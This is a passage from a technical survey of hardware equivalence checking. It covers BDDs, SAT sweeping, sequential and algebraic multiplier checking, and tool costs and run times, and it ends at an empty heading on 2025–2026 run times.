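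Under these rules, two functions are equal exactly when their diagrams have the same shape, a theorem that Kunz credits to Randal Bryant's 1986 paper. The checker builds each gate's diagram from the diagrams of its inputs, then only has to compare the diagrams at the outputs. The one-line selector and the four NAND gates produce the same diagram, with three decision nodes. The faulty netlist's diagram also has three nodes, but when s is 1 and a is 0, it leads to the node for b instead of to 0.

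The order in which a diagram tests the inputs can greatly affect its size. If the diagram for the selector tests a and b before s, it needs five tests instead of three, because it has to keep track of both values until s determines which one to use. Kunz gives an example with six inputs in three pairs, where the output is 1 if both inputs in any pair are 1. The diagram needs 6 tests if the inputs in each pair are tested together, but 14 if one input from every pair is tested before any of their partners. With 20 pairs, the two orders need 40 tests and about 2.1 million.

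Some circuits have no good order. Kunz notes that the diagram for a multiplier grows exponentially with the number of input bits, whichever order the checker uses. SAT solvers gradually replaced BDDs as the core of equivalence checkers, mainly because of these memory limits. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places the heyday of BDDs before 2000. BDDs remain useful for small pieces of logic.

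### Sweeping from inputs to outputs

SAT solvers also struggle with large miters. Kunz explains why by comparing equivalence checking with finding test inputs that reveal manufacturing defects, which solvers do well. Those inputs are for a sensibly designed circuit, where redundant logic tends to be confined to small areas. By contrast, the miter of two equal circuits may contain thousands of gates that together only compute the constant 0, and the solver has to prove this with no obvious place to start.

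Checkers avoid this difficulty by using the similarity between the two designs. Synthesis tools mostly rewrite small areas at a time, so many wires inside the netlist still carry the same value as some wire in the reference. If the checker can prove these internal matches first, the outputs become easy to prove equal. *Functional Comparison of Logic Designs for VLSI Circuits* (Berman and Trevillyan, 2003; first published in 1989) proposed replacing one hard question about two circuits with several easier ones about smaller circuits.

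The usual way of doing this today is SAT sweeping, and the selector is large enough to demonstrate it. Suppose the checker has built the reference from plain gates. The signal p1 is "s AND a", p2 is "(NOT s) AND b", and r is "p1 OR p2". The checker applies a few random inputs to both circuits and writes down the value of each signal. Each column below is one random input:

```
s    1 0 1 0
a    1 1 0 0
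b    0 1 1 0

p1   1 0 0 0        n2   0 1 1 1
p2   0 1 0 0        n3   1 0 1 1
r    1 1 0 0        y    1 1 0 0
```

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call such a row of values a signature in *A Semi-Tensor Product based Circuit Simulation for SAT-sweeping*. Signals with different signatures cannot be equal, so the checker needs to consider only signals whose signatures match or are opposites. Here the signatures of p1 and n2 are opposites, as are those of p2 and n3. The outputs r and y and the input a all have the same signature.

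The last match is a coincidence. When the checker uses the SAT solver to test whether a and r can differ, the solver finds s = 0, a = 1, b = 0, where the selector outputs b. The checker adds this input as a fifth column and simulates again. The signature of a now differs from that of r and y, so a drops out of their group. In a large circuit, one such counterexample can split many groups at once and avoid many solver calls.

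The other matches are real, and the checker proves them in order from the inputs towards the outputs, so that each proof can build on the earlier ones and stay small. It first shows that n2 is always the opposite of p1, which involves only two gates. It then merges the two signals so that both circuits use the same wire, and does the same for n3 and p2. At the outputs, it only has to prove that a NAND gate with inverted inputs behaves like an OR gate.

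One of the industrial circuits that Chen and colleagues tested has a miter of 12,499 gates. Simulating about a million random inputs took less than a tenth of a second and left 113 pairs of signals to prove. Many of these had the same structure as another pair, so only 48 needed their own proof.

To save work, checkers also use structural hashing, which merges gates of the same type that have the same inputs, before any simulation. They let the solver reuse what it derived in earlier queries. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (Swords, 2018) describes an interface for solvers that work this way, along with a sweeping program that Swords proved correct, assuming the solver has no bugs.

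Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024), in *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, measured how much these shortcuts help. They compared each of 324 circuits from a hardware verification contest with an exact copy of itself. Their solver, Kissat, proved all 324 pairs equivalent within 5,000 seconds each. With sweeping and a technique similar to structural hashing switched off, it proved only 296, so even identical circuits can be hard for a solver that is given only clauses.

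### False alarms from cutting a circuit

Sweeping finds places where the checker can cut a large cone. Once the checker has proved that a wire in one circuit matches a wire in the other, it can replace both with a single new input and ignore the logic behind them. The remaining problem is smaller, but it leaves out any limits that logic placed on which combinations of values the new inputs can take.

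In an example adapted from Liu and Young, n1 is "x OR y" and n2 is "y AND z". One circuit outputs "n1 AND n2" and the other outputs n2. The circuits are equal, because n2 can be 1 only if y is 1, and then n1 is 1 as well. But if the checker cuts at n1 and n2 and treats them as free inputs, it will try n1 = 0 and n2 = 1. The first circuit then outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so the checker finds a difference that no values of x, y and z can produce.

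Using cuts can produce a false mismatch but never a false proof of equivalence. If two pieces of logic agree for every combination of values at the cut, they also agree for the combinations that actually occur. A correct proof that uses cuts therefore holds for the whole circuit. A mismatch may involve a combination that never occurs, so the checker must investigate it before reporting a bug.

Kunz lists several ways to do so. The checker can look for real inputs that produce the suspicious values, but there may be too many of these values to check. It can move the cut back towards the inputs until the mismatch disappears, but then its BDDs may become too large. Liu and Young's program chooses up to eight cuts for each signal in three different ways, and treats a pair as undecided if none works. A SAT solver can avoid the issue by working on the uncut circuit. According to Kunz, this is its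 main advantage over BDDs, which were otherwise much faster for finding internal matches.

### How fast recent engines are

Sweeping already works very well on ordinary logic. Biere and colleagues also compared each of the 324 contest circuits with an optimized version of itself. ABC, a free tool from Berkeley that researchers commonly use as a baseline, proved 320 of the pairs equivalent. However, ABC had also done the optimizing, so these pairs may have been easier for its checker than a netlist from another developer's tool would be.

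Most research since 2025 has focused on checking very large circuits faster and on datapaths, the parts of a chip that do arithmetic. Liu and Young ran the check on a graphics processor (GPU), which can run thousands of simple calculations at once. Their program tries every input of a small piece of logic instead of using a SAT solver. It proved four of nine large test cases on its own. When ABC was used to complete the rest, the combination was on average 4.89 times as fast as ABC alone.

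In the most extreme case, a circuit that computes logarithms, ABC had not finished after 122 days, while the new GPU program took 1.4 days. But Cadence's commercial checker Conformal, running on 16 processor threads, also took about 1.4 days. Over all nine cases, the new program was on average 4.88 times as fast as Conformal, but on one it was about 30 times slower. The researchers also made the test cases by repeatedly doubling smaller circuits. The logarithm case amounts to 1,024 copies of a circuit with 32 inputs, which suits a method that tries every possible input to small pieces of a circuit.

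Chen and colleagues combined SAT solving and exhaustive simulation in a program called HybridCEC. For each pair of signals, it uses the number and arrangement of XOR gates to estimate which method will be faster. In the circuit with 48 pairs, simulation could settle 10 that the solver could not, while the solver took under a hundredth of a second to prove 16 on which simulation failed. HybridCEC proved 45 of 50 industrial datapath circuits within an hour each, while ABC proved 25. It was over 100 times as fast as ABC on 30% of them, and ABC was faster on only one, a small circuit.

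Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *FastLEC*, added BDDs to the mix and used a trained model to predict how long the solver and the BDDs would take on each problem. They gave each program one hour per circuit on 368 datapath miters:

| Program | Hardware | Proved, out of 368 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 core | 67 |
| HybridCEC | 1 core | 251 |
| FastLEC | 1 core | 254 |
| PDP-CEC, an earlier parallel program | 32 cores | 266 |
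| FastLEC | 32 cores | 340 |
| FastLEC | 32 cores and a GPU | 368 |

The paper's headline figure is that FastLEC proves about five times as many circuits as ABC, but FastLEC ran on 32 cores and ABC on one. On a single core, FastLEC is barely ahead of HybridCEC. Its advantage comes mainly from using extra cores well, and much of that depends on how it decides the number of cores to give each method. With a simpler rule that picked one method at a time, FastLEC proved only 267 circuits on the same 32 cores.

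The same paper shows why no single method is enough. On a miter of two 12-bit multipliers, the SAT solver took 435 seconds, the BDD program 0.66 seconds and exhaustive simulation on one core 0.1 seconds. With 13 bits, the SAT solver did not finish. Exhaustive simulation reached 17 bits on one core, simulating about 17 billion inputs in 17 minutes, and 20 bits on a GPU. Each extra bit in both numbers multiplies the number of inputs by four, so faster hardware adds only a few bits.

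Another approach is to prepare the miter better before running the solver. In *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) group the gates of both circuits into small blocks with up to four inputs, choosing the blocks to make the two sides as similar as possible. The average time per problem, counting each unsolved problem as two hours, fell from 494 to 42 seconds for Kissat and from 277 to 93 seconds for ABC. Almost all of the gain was in speed on problems these two programs could already solve, since the number solved rose only from 1,729 to 1,731 for Kissat and stayed at 1,735 for ABC.

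*ReVEAL* (2025) describes a program that predicts which multiplier architecture an optimized netlist came from. The program then picks a multiplier of the same type from a library of verified designs and uses it as the reference, so that the two circuits resemble each other.

*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) tests SAT solvers tailored automatically to one kind of problem. For circuit equivalence, the best of them relied on sweeping and was three times as fast as the baseline. It solved three of four validation problems, while the baseline solved one. Another tailored solver was slower than the baseline and solved none. Four problems are too few to show much about either solver.

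*FORWORD* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies sweeping to multi-bit numbers instead of single bits. In the paper's first example, a multiplication, ABC came close to the one-hour limit at 16 bits, while a solver that treats each number as a unit took the same short time at every width. The second example compared a plain multiplier with one that had optional steps before and after it, all switched off. Kissat was the fastest here because it could find the matching internal signals. FORWORD combines the two methods, looking for matching numbers inside the circuits and merging them as it goes.

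## Designs that the basic check cannot settle

A correct netlist does not always pass a combinational check. If synthesis has moved or removed registers, the checker cannot pair up the registers of the two designs. If the RTL leaves some values unspecified, two correct netlists can differ. If synthesis has rearranged a multiplier, the check may run out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Engineers have responded by using stronger checks and by keeping synthesis tools from making changes that the combinational check cannot handle.

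### Registers without partners

Both circuits below add two four-bit numbers and output the sum one clock tick later. Version A stores the numbers and then adds them, while Version B adds them and then stores the sum.

```
// version A: store, then add
always @(posedge clk) begin
  ra <= a;
  rb <= b;
end
assign sum = ra + rb;

// version B: add, then store
always @(posedge clk) rs <= a + b;
assign sum = rs;
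```

All registers start at 0. Three ticks might go like this:

| Tick | a and b | ra and rb after the tick | Output of A | rs, the output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 and 1 | 7 and 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |

The two versions' outputs match after every tick, but their registers do not correspond. Version A has eight flip-flops and version B has five. At the second tick, ra and rb both change while rs stays the same. A combinational check therefore has no register pairs to compare.

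Engineers call this kind of move retiming. It helps when the logic on one side of a register is too slow for the clock and the logic on the other side has time to spare. In *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence*, KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava describe it as a common repair on Intel's graphics designs and note that engineers often introduce bugs when they fix slow paths.

Synthesis can also merge two registers that always hold the same value, delete a register whose value never changes, or re-encode a controller's states. A controller with three states might store them as 00, 01 and 10 in two flip-flops, or as 001, 010 and 100 in three. The longer code uses more flip-flops but needs less logic to recognize each state.

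Even when every register survives, the checker may have trouble matching the two designs. Wilson (2003), in *Issues lurk behind formal equivalence checking*, explains that some tools rename signals or shift the borders of logic cones. The checker then has to match the designs by the shape of the network, which is slow and sometimes needs human help. Synopsys was therefore starting to have its tools record their changes for the checker.

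### Comparing behavior over time

A sequential check treats the two designs as a single machine. Both halves start from their reset values and receive the same inputs, and the tool checks whether their outputs can ever differ.

The state of the combined machine is the values in all its registers. The two adders have 13 flip-flops between them, so there are 8,192 possible states. The outputs differ in 7,936 of these, for example when ra and rb are both 1 and rs is 7. But the circuits never enter such a state, because rs always receives the sum of the numbers that ra and rb receive. They can reach only 256 states, one for each combination of ra and rb, and the outputs agree in all of them.

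The checker can find the reachable states by starting from reset and repeatedly adding every state that one more tick can lead to, until a round adds nothing new. For the adders, the first round finds all 256 reachable states and the second finds no more. The checker can also search backwards from the states in which the outputs differ. For the adders, this search ends immediately because no state leads to any of them.

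Each extra flip-flop doubles the number of possible states. Jiang and Villa estimate that tools could handle about 10^4 states in the 1980s, when they listed states one by one. BDDs, which represent whole sets of states at once, raised this to about 10^30 in the 1990s, and SAT solvers to about 10^100 in the 2000s. But 10^100 states correspond to only about 330 flip-flops, and a large chip has many thousands.

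Counterexamples can also be much longer than in a combinational check, where a single set of input values is enough. If two designs contain a 64-bit counter and behave differently only when it reaches its highest value, the first difference appears after about 585 years at a billion ticks per second.

The combinational problem is co-NP-complete, while Jiang and Villa show that the sequential one is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every co-NP problem, and computer scientists generally believe it also includes much harder ones.

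*On Some Transformation Invariants Under Retiming and Resynthesis* proves that the problem is no easier when the two designs differ only by changes that synthesis tools actually make. If a tool has alternately moved registers and rewritten logic, and the checker does not know which steps it took, the problem is as hard as the general one. The paper therefore recommends a conservative approach to design.

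### Induction with more than registers

In practice, checkers try to avoid listing states. The combinational check already uses induction to show that paired registers stay equal from one tick to the next. A sequential checker can extend this induction to internal wires.

In version A, the wire that carries ra + rb always has the same value as register rs in version B. Simulating a few ticks is enough to identify this pair as a candidate, and a short proof confirms the match. At reset, all three registers hold 0, so the wire and rs are both 0. At every later tick, ra and rb store a and b while rs stores a + b, so the wire and rs still match.

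The induction is harder if each design waits one tick longer. Version A now stores the numbers twice before adding them, and version B stores the sum twice. The outputs still agree at every tick. But agreement at the current tick doesn't constrain the first row of registers, whose values will reach the outputs at the next tick. The checker can fill that row with values that no real run would produce, so the induction step fails.

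One remedy is to assume agreement over two ticks instead of one. After two ticks, both rows contain only values that came from the inputs, so the step succeeds. Jiang and Villa explain that assuming agreement over enough ticks settles any pair of designs, provided the checker considers only runs that never visit the same state twice. However, the number of ticks needed can grow exponentially with the number of registers.

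Some changes to registers don't need these methods. In *Combinational Techniques for Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Savoj, Berthelot and colleagues proved theorems about when a combinational check is enough, and these cover many forms of clock gating. Checkers have also long had special methods for retiming. Synopsys's Formality could already handle a large set of retimed circuits when Netolická set out to improve its support for retiming in *Equivalence checking of retimed circuits*.

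### Sequential checking at IBM

IBM's sequential checker became available around 2004, according to Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification*. IBM used it mainly to compare the RTL before and after a change to the registers, rather than to compare RTL with gates. Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues explain in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* that engineers made most of these changes by hand, in the RTL, because IBM's processors needed very high performance. Synthesis then left the registers alone, and a combinational check covered the step from the new RTL to the gates.

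The program, SixthSense, extends sweeping to behavior over time. It uses simulation, names and structure to guess which gates in the two designs always agree, then merges them provisionally and tries to prove every guess. If a proof fails or runs out of resources, SixthSense separates those gates and starts again with the remaining guesses. Baumgartner and colleagues say this works for designs with tens of thousands of registers, partly because IBM's engineers know the state a chip starts in. Methods that do not assume a known starting state are mostly limited to hundreds of registers, or sometimes a few thousand.

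The two versions are often meant to behave differently. A new version may take one tick longer, or its outputs may differ while it is idle and its clock is off. The engineer has to tell the checker which inputs to exclude and when to ignore the outputs. Every exception makes the proof cover less, and a wrong one could hide a bug. IBM therefore turned the assumptions behind its sequential checks into assertions and tested them separately, in simulation or with other formal tools.

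IBM used the checker widely on POWER7, an eight-core server processor. Designers ran it themselves after changes meant to affect only speed, power or area, and so avoided rerunning long test suites. Late in the project, when all the functions were in place, IBM checked new RTL releases from the smallest blocks up to the whole chip. At each level, the checker treated the blocks below as black boxes. On several projects that moved an existing design to a newer manufacturing process, this procedure completely replaced the low-level tests.

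Paruthi was describing one of IBM's own tools, but engineers at Intel had similar experiences. KiranKumar and colleagues report that Intel's formal proofs for the arithmetic in a graphics design used to take three to five days on ten machines. Comparing a new version with one they had already proved correct took less than an hour on one machine. The engineers also used equivalence checking on "chicken bits", switches that let a company disable a risky new feature after manufacture, to check that the new design behaved exactly like the old one with the feature off.

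### Optimizations left unused

IBM's engineers could move registers because they could check the result. Elsewhere, the combinational check limited what designers would attempt. Baumgartner and colleagues write that many companies required this check, so designers had to make any register changes in the RTL itself. They usually had to test the RTL again afterward, and some teams accepted a worse design rather than risk a late bug.

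In *Equivalency checking verifies sequential changes*, Dale, MacKay and Krishnaswami (2005) describe the same caution. Near a deadline, with test suites that took days or weeks to run, most engineers chose the least invasive change. They avoided major changes to registers even when those would have saved the most power. The three worked for Calypto, which sold a sequential checker, so they had a reason to emphasize the problem. But the IBM team, writing about a tool it used internally, gave much the same account.

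Synthesis tools followed the same restriction. Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues say in *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow* that combinational synthesis is the most popular kind in commercial use, and often the only one. They link this to verification, since commercial customers almost always require a formal proof and sequential proofs are much harder to obtain. Clock gating and retiming are exceptions, and the tools have special support for them.

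The same paper, from Synopsys and the Swiss university EPFL, also gives the best measurement of what is lost under this restriction. The researchers built a synthesis flow that accounts for which register values can occur. For example, it merges registers that agree in every reachable state and removes logic that never affects the outputs. The synthesizer passes information about its changes to the checker, which can use sequential methods only in the affected areas and the faster combinational check everywhere else.

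The researchers tried this on ten commercial designs and measured the results after the tools had placed the cells and routed the wires. On average, the circuits became 2.0% smaller and used 1.9% less power. The largest savings were 3.6% in area and 5.4% in power, and every design passed its equivalence check.

These savings are modest, which suggests that designers gave up fairly little in return for an easy proof. But the true figure could be higher or lower. Ten designs are a small sample, and Synopsys has an interest in the result because it sells synthesis tools. The experiment also left out optimizations that the new checker could not confirm, as well as larger redesigns that engineers never tried because retesting would have taken too long. Even 2% can be worth having on a chip made in large numbers.

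Jiang and Villa describe one compromise between fixing every register and fixing none, in which the designer requires some registers to stay visible to the checker and lets synthesis change the others. Fixing more registers makes the check easier but gives the synthesis tool less freedom, and if every register is fixed, the tool can perform only combinational synthesis.

### Values the RTL leaves open

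Unspecified values cause trouble even when all the registers match. Here is a selector with three data inputs and a two-bit control signal s:

```
case (s)
  2'b00:   y = a;
  2'b01:   y = b;
  2'b10:   y = c;
  default: y = 1'bx;
endcase
```

The designer does not expect s ever to be 11, so the last line lets synthesis choose any output for that case. This saves gates, because two ordinary selectors are now enough. A tool can connect them in at least two ways:

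| s | Allowed by the RTL | Netlist 1 | Netlist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | a | a | a |
| 01 | b | b | b |
| 10 | c | c | c |
| 11 | anything | c | b |

Netlist 1 outputs c if the first bit of s is 1. Otherwise it uses the second bit to choose between a and b. Netlist 2 starts with the second bit and outputs b if it is 1. Both netlists are correct, but either would need extra logic if the RTL required a 0 in the last case.

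When the RTL allows more than one output for an input, the check must test whether the netlist's output is always an allowed one, rather than whether the two designs are strictly equivalent. To do this, the miter needs an extra signal that is 1 whenever the RTL allows any value, and it reports a difference only when that signal is 0.

Each netlist is a valid implementation of the RTL, but the RTL is not a valid implementation of either netlist, because it allows outputs that the netlist never produces. Like the OR and XOR gates in Feng and Abraham's example, the two netlists fail a direct comparison, because at s = 11, b = 1, c = 0, netlist 1 outputs 0 and netlist 2 outputs 1.

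Engineers run into this when they synthesize the same RTL a second time with different settings. In *TIP OF THE MONTH*, an old post now on Cadence's user forum, surlung warns that comparing the new netlist with the old one typically does not work, though it is usually faster than comparing the new netlist with the RTL. RTL almost always contains unspecified values, and synthesis may use them differently each time. In surlung's experience, this could happen even with the same computer, tool version and script. The solution is to check each netlist against the RTL. If an engineer later edits a netlist that has passed, comparing the edited version with the one that passed is fine.

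Passing the check does not show that the unspecified case never occurs. If s becomes 11 on the finished chip, the output depends on how the synthesis tool filled in that case to save gates. The designer needs a separate proof, or at least thorough tests, to rule that case out.

An unspecified value can make a design fail an equivalence check against itself, because the checker may start a register without a reset at 0 in one copy and at 1 in the other. Intel's engineers used this effect to find bugs. They first set all such registers to 0 in both copies and confirmed that the copies matched. Then they removed this restriction and used any new counterexample to identify an unknown value that could reach an output. They also tried a faster version, with every such register at 0 in one copy and at 1 in the other, but this can miss problems that appear only when a single copy has a mixture of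 0s and 1s.

### Why multipliers are hard

Jiang and Villa say that combinational checks are generally efficient in practice, except for arithmetic. This exception includes multipliers, even though they are combinational and all their inputs and outputs may match.

A hardware multiplier works much like long multiplication on paper. For two 64-bit numbers, it first produces 4,096 one-bit products, each from a single AND gate. It then adds these products together until two rows remain, and a final adder combines the rows. *ReVEAL* lists five common arrangements for the reduction to two rows and nine designs for the final adder. A circuit may also use Booth encoding, which processes several bits of one number at a time and produces different intermediate products.

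This variety defeats sweeping, which depends on finding matching signals inside the two circuits. Suppose two circuits each add four rows, p, q, r and s. The first adds them in order, so it computes p + q and then p + q + r. The second computes p + q and r + s separately, then adds the results. No wire in the first circuit carries r + s. The two circuits may share the one-bit products and agree at the outputs, but have few matching signals in between. A SAT solver then has to prove, bit by bit, that the order of addition makes no difference.

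BDDs fail on multipliers for another reason. A BDD for an adder can read the two numbers one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest, and only has to keep track of one carry bit. But the middle bits of a product depend on combinations of almost all the lower bits of both numbers, so halfway through, the diagram needs separate branches for a huge number of different values of the bits already read. Kunz noted that no input order avoids this exponential growth.

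### Checking multiplication with algebra

Algebra offers a way around both problems. Treat each wire as a number that is either 0 or 1. Then "x AND y" is the product xy, "NOT x" is 1 − x, and "x XOR y" is x + y − 2xy. The smallest adder, which adds two bits, outputs a sum bit s and a carry bit c. Since the carry is worth twice as much as the sum bit, the total is

```
s + 2c  =  (x + y - 2xy) + 2xy  =  x + y
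```

The products cancel, and what remains is exactly what the adder should compute. A two-bit multiplier needs two of these small adders:

```
p = a0*b1      q = a1*b0      t = a1*b1

out0 = a0*b0
out1 = p XOR q      c1   = p AND q
out2 = t XOR c1     out3 = t AND c1

out0 + 2*out1 + 4*out2 + 8*out3
  = out0 + 2*out1 + 4*(t + c1)
  = out0 + 2*(p + q) + 4*t
  = a0*b0 + 2*a0*b1 + 2*a1*b0 + 4*a1*b1
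  = (a0 + 2*a1) * (b0 + 2*b1)
```

The calculation starts with the value of the whole output and works back to the inputs, replacing each signal with the formula for its gate. The final formula is the product of the two input numbers, so the circuit is correct for every input. The method does not require testing any inputs or finding a second multiplier that resembles the first.

Algebraic rewriting works well when the program can match each sum bit to its carry bit. Synthesis often makes these pairs hard to identify by merging and rearranging gates. The program may then expand a sum bit long before it reaches the matching carry, so the products do not cancel and the formula keeps growing. An XOR of three signals expands to 7 terms, and an XOR of 20 signals expands to more than a million.

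ReVEAL uses a similar multiplier from a verified library as the reference, which avoids applying algebra to the optimized circuit. The library has 64 multipliers for each bit width, and an algebraic program proved them correct in their unoptimized form. A trained model picks the reference based on the logic behind the lowest and highest output bits of the optimized circuit's netlist.

A wrong prediction cannot cause a false pass, because the comparison still has to succeed, but it can slow the check. In one test, a 64-bit multiplier took 3 seconds to check against the right design. With the wrong final adder, the time ranged from about 3 seconds to well over an hour. The program therefore tries its top three predictions in parallel, which included the correct final adder in 98% of cases.

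The researchers tested 64-bit and 128-bit multipliers, 64 designs of each, and optimized each design with two different scripts. Every program had an hour per circuit:

| Program | 64-bit, proved out of 128 | 128-bit, proved out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| AMulet2, algebra | 11 | 11 |
| RevSCA2, algebra with a search for hidden adders | 80 | 70 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt, algebra with improved ordering | 107 | 84 |
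| ReVEAL | 128 | 127 |

AMulet2 had verified the library, so its poor results here show how much harder optimization makes the algebra. ReVEAL's score was near-perfect, but the test circuits came from the same two multiplier generators as the library, and the researchers left out one generator's Booth-encoded designs because Yosys could not read them. An engineer's unusual multiplier design might not resemble anything in the library.

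The researchers also compared ReVEAL with RefSCAT, which rebuilds a reference multiplier from the adders it finds in the optimized netlist. On eight heavily optimized 128-bit circuits, ReVEAL averaged about 70 seconds and RefSCAT about 930, though RefSCAT was faster on one of them. The RefSCAT times came from the RefSCAT paper, so the two programs may have run on different computers.

Having the original RTL helps, because a multiplication appears there as a plain "*". Cadence's checker can use that symbol to work out how synthesis built the multiplier, which is one reason surlung recommends checking against the RTL. FORWORD also relies on this word-level view.

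### From a C program to RTL

Many designs begin as a program in C, C++ or SystemC, an extension of C++ for modeling hardware. The program describes what to calculate but often leaves out clock ticks and registers. Checking RTL against the program requires all the methods above, because the two have different registers and timing, and usually different arithmetic.

The engineer first has to specify which results the checker should compare. Dale and colleagues give an example with two circuits that average four numbers. One receives all four at once, while the other reads one per cycle. The first circuit's output in cycle N should equal the second's in cycle 4N + 1. With this rule, the checker can compare complete calculations instead of individual cycles.

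The checker can then remove time from the problem by unrolling the RTL. If a calculation takes five ticks, the checker makes five copies of the logic and connects the register inputs of each copy to the register outputs of the next. It can unroll a loop in the C program in the same way if the number of repetitions has a fixed limit. Both sides are now combinational circuits, so the checker can build an ordinary miter.

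Arm has used this kind of check on its floating-point units, which do arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts. *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking* describes Arm's partnership with Calypto, which began in 2014. The reference came from a C/C++ model that Arm already maintained. Over two years, the partners proved various floating-point operations correct on four generations of high-end Cortex-A processors.

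Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the range of possible references in *EquivFusion*, which presents a free tool that accepts C++, RTL, netlists and programs for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. In one demonstration, the tool proved that a circuit for sorting eight numbers matched a C++ program that used a different sorting algorithm. The tool is meant for blocks that mainly do arithmetic, not for communication protocols or other designs that consist mostly of control logic. The paper's examples are also tiny compared with a floating-point unit.

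Another demonstration compared a PyTorch program with a netlist. Both multiplied two pairs of eight-bit numbers and added the results. The two were equivalent with eight-bit outputs but not with 32-bit outputs, because the circuit extended intermediate results to more bits in a way that the PyTorch program did not. The lowest eight bits were the same, so the eight-bit comparison did not reveal the difference. The counterexample showed that the program and the circuit handled large results differently, but the engineers still had to decide which behavior they wanted.

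## What the checking stage costs and what it saves

Equivalence checking takes machine time, software licenses and engineers' hours, and a design team must repeat it each time the netlist changes. But it lets the team skip most gate-level simulation. Most published figures are for machine time because it is the easiest of the three to measure, even though people do much of the work.

### Setup, false alarms and unfinished checks

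Before running a check, an engineer has to specify where to find the cell descriptions, which constraints apply and how to match registers whose names have changed. Golson, the consultant who spent a year checking hand-edited netlists, found this setup much easier in Synopsys's Formality than in Chrysalis's Design VERIFYer. Design VERIFYer read each cell's behavior from simulation models, which added time and complexity, while Formality could read the synthesis library directly. Formality also compared how registers behave, so Golson did not have to list every matching pair of flip-flops.

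Engineers can match renamed registers in bulk by writing a rule, such as one that pairs every name ending in "_reg" in one design with the same name without the ending in the other. If the rule is too broad, it pairs the wrong registers, and someone has to find out why the comparisons fail. Golson quotes a Synopsys specialist who explained that Formality used to restart the whole matching step after every correction. By 2002 it kept its existing matches and applied a new rule only to the remaining registers, so an overly broad rule did less damage.

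A failed comparison looks much the same whether the cause is a bug, a wrong pair, a missing constraint or a combination of register values that never occurs on the running chip. In each case, the engineer has to trace the counterexample through the gates. Golson praised Design VERIFYer for listing the netlist wires that matched each RTL signal. He could see, for example, that wire n15216 carried the signal make_it_idle and wire n15221 carried its inverse.

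Engineers also have to trace failures in simulation, which is often harder. Paruthi reports that IBM's sequential checker gave designers short counterexamples close to the fault, whereas a mismatch in simulation could take many clock cycles to reach an output.

An unfinished check can take longer to resolve than a failed one, because the engineer has no counterexample to trace. *Conformal struggles to resolve abort points (due to complex logic)*, an old post on Cadence's user forum from a user listed as "archive", describes a design with about 4,000 compare points. Conformal quickly settled all but 40, and extra effort settings reduced the number to 17. Formality finished the whole design in 60 to 90 minutes. The 17 unresolved points were only 0.4% of the total, but any of them could have contained a bug, so Conformal's result did not count as a pass.

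The engineer can then try other settings, split the difficult cone by hand, or rerun synthesis with fewer optimizations. Cadence's Conformal AI Studio tries several settings automatically and uses machine learning to resolve unfinished comparisons. According to slides from ISPD, a conference on the physical design of chips, setup is trial and error, and designers give up speed, power or area to get a pass. Checking can therefore make the chip worse instead of lengthening the schedule. In the experiment by Synopsys and EPFL, one part of this loss was about 2% of area and power.

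### Licenses and repeated runs

Sellers of chip design software usually negotiate prices with each customer, but old sales figures give a rough idea of what customers paid. Verplex had sales of $10.5 million in fiscal 2000 and 150 customers by March 2001, or about $70,000 per customer. The average was probably higher, since Verplex had fewer customers for most of that year. The figures for Chrysalis, which come from slightly different years, suggest about $40,000. Neither number is the price of a license, since some customers probably bought one license and others dozens.

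The number of licenses also limits how many checks a team can run at once. Design VERIFYer needed one license to read in a design and another to compare two designs. Golson liked this because he could prepare one comparison while another ran on a different machine. He also liked that Formality let him test matching rules without tying up a license.

Design teams check most blocks many times. In Synopsys' undated interview *Innovations in Formality Equivalence Checking*, Todd Buzan says that a block goes through about 50 synthesis runs in an average project. He says customers would like to run synthesis more often, but long or inconclusive equivalence checks prevent it. Buzan was promoting a faster version of Formality, so he had a reason to stress the problem. Still, if one check takes four hours, 50 checks of a single block take 200 hours of machine time.

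Late edits to a design add more checking runs. According to the ISPD slides, whose timeline ends in 2023, projects once had one or two late edits of 1 to 20 gates each, but edits had since become 100 times as numerous and 1,000 times as large. An engineer who has changed a few gates may not need to repeat the whole check straight away. Golson found that Formality could quickly check a single output and ignore the rest, which was possible but "painful" in Design VERIFYer.

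### Golson's measurements from 2002

Golson's post includes run times for 63 designs, each with two gate-level netlists to compare. He used a 750 MHz Sun workstation for all of them. In 37 cases the two netlists had the same structure, and in the other 26 they did not. These are some of the results, in hours of processor time:

| Cells | Structure of the two netlists | Design VERIFYer | Formality |
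|---|---|---|---|
| 100,143 | identical | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 104,761 | different | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 108,025 | different | 202.2, with some points unresolved | 0.6 |
| 26,780 (two designs) | different | stopped after 531 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 1,282,859 | different | not tried | 3.9 |

The first three designs are almost the same size. Design VERIFYer took about six minutes on the first and three hours on the second, but ran for more than eight days on the third without finishing.

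The two designs of 26,780 cells are about a quarter as large. Golson stopped Design VERIFYer after 531 hours, or 22 days, while Formality finished each in about 40 minutes. Neither design contained flip-flops, so the checker could not use registers to divide the logic into smaller cones, which may partly explain why they were so hard. Formality took only 3.9 hours on a design with 48 times as many cells.

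When the two netlists had the same structure, however, Design VERIFYer could match signals by name, and it was then at least as fast as Formality and used less memory. Even for a circuit of 343 cells, Formality needed over 850 megabytes, while Design VERIFYer needed 16.

Golson concluded that the size of a design does not perfectly predict run time. His figures support the stronger conclusion that the checker's algorithm and the structural differences between the netlists mattered far more than the number of cells. The run times are now only of historical interest because they come from one consultant's designs, two old programs and a computer much slower than today's.

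### Run times in 2025 and 2026

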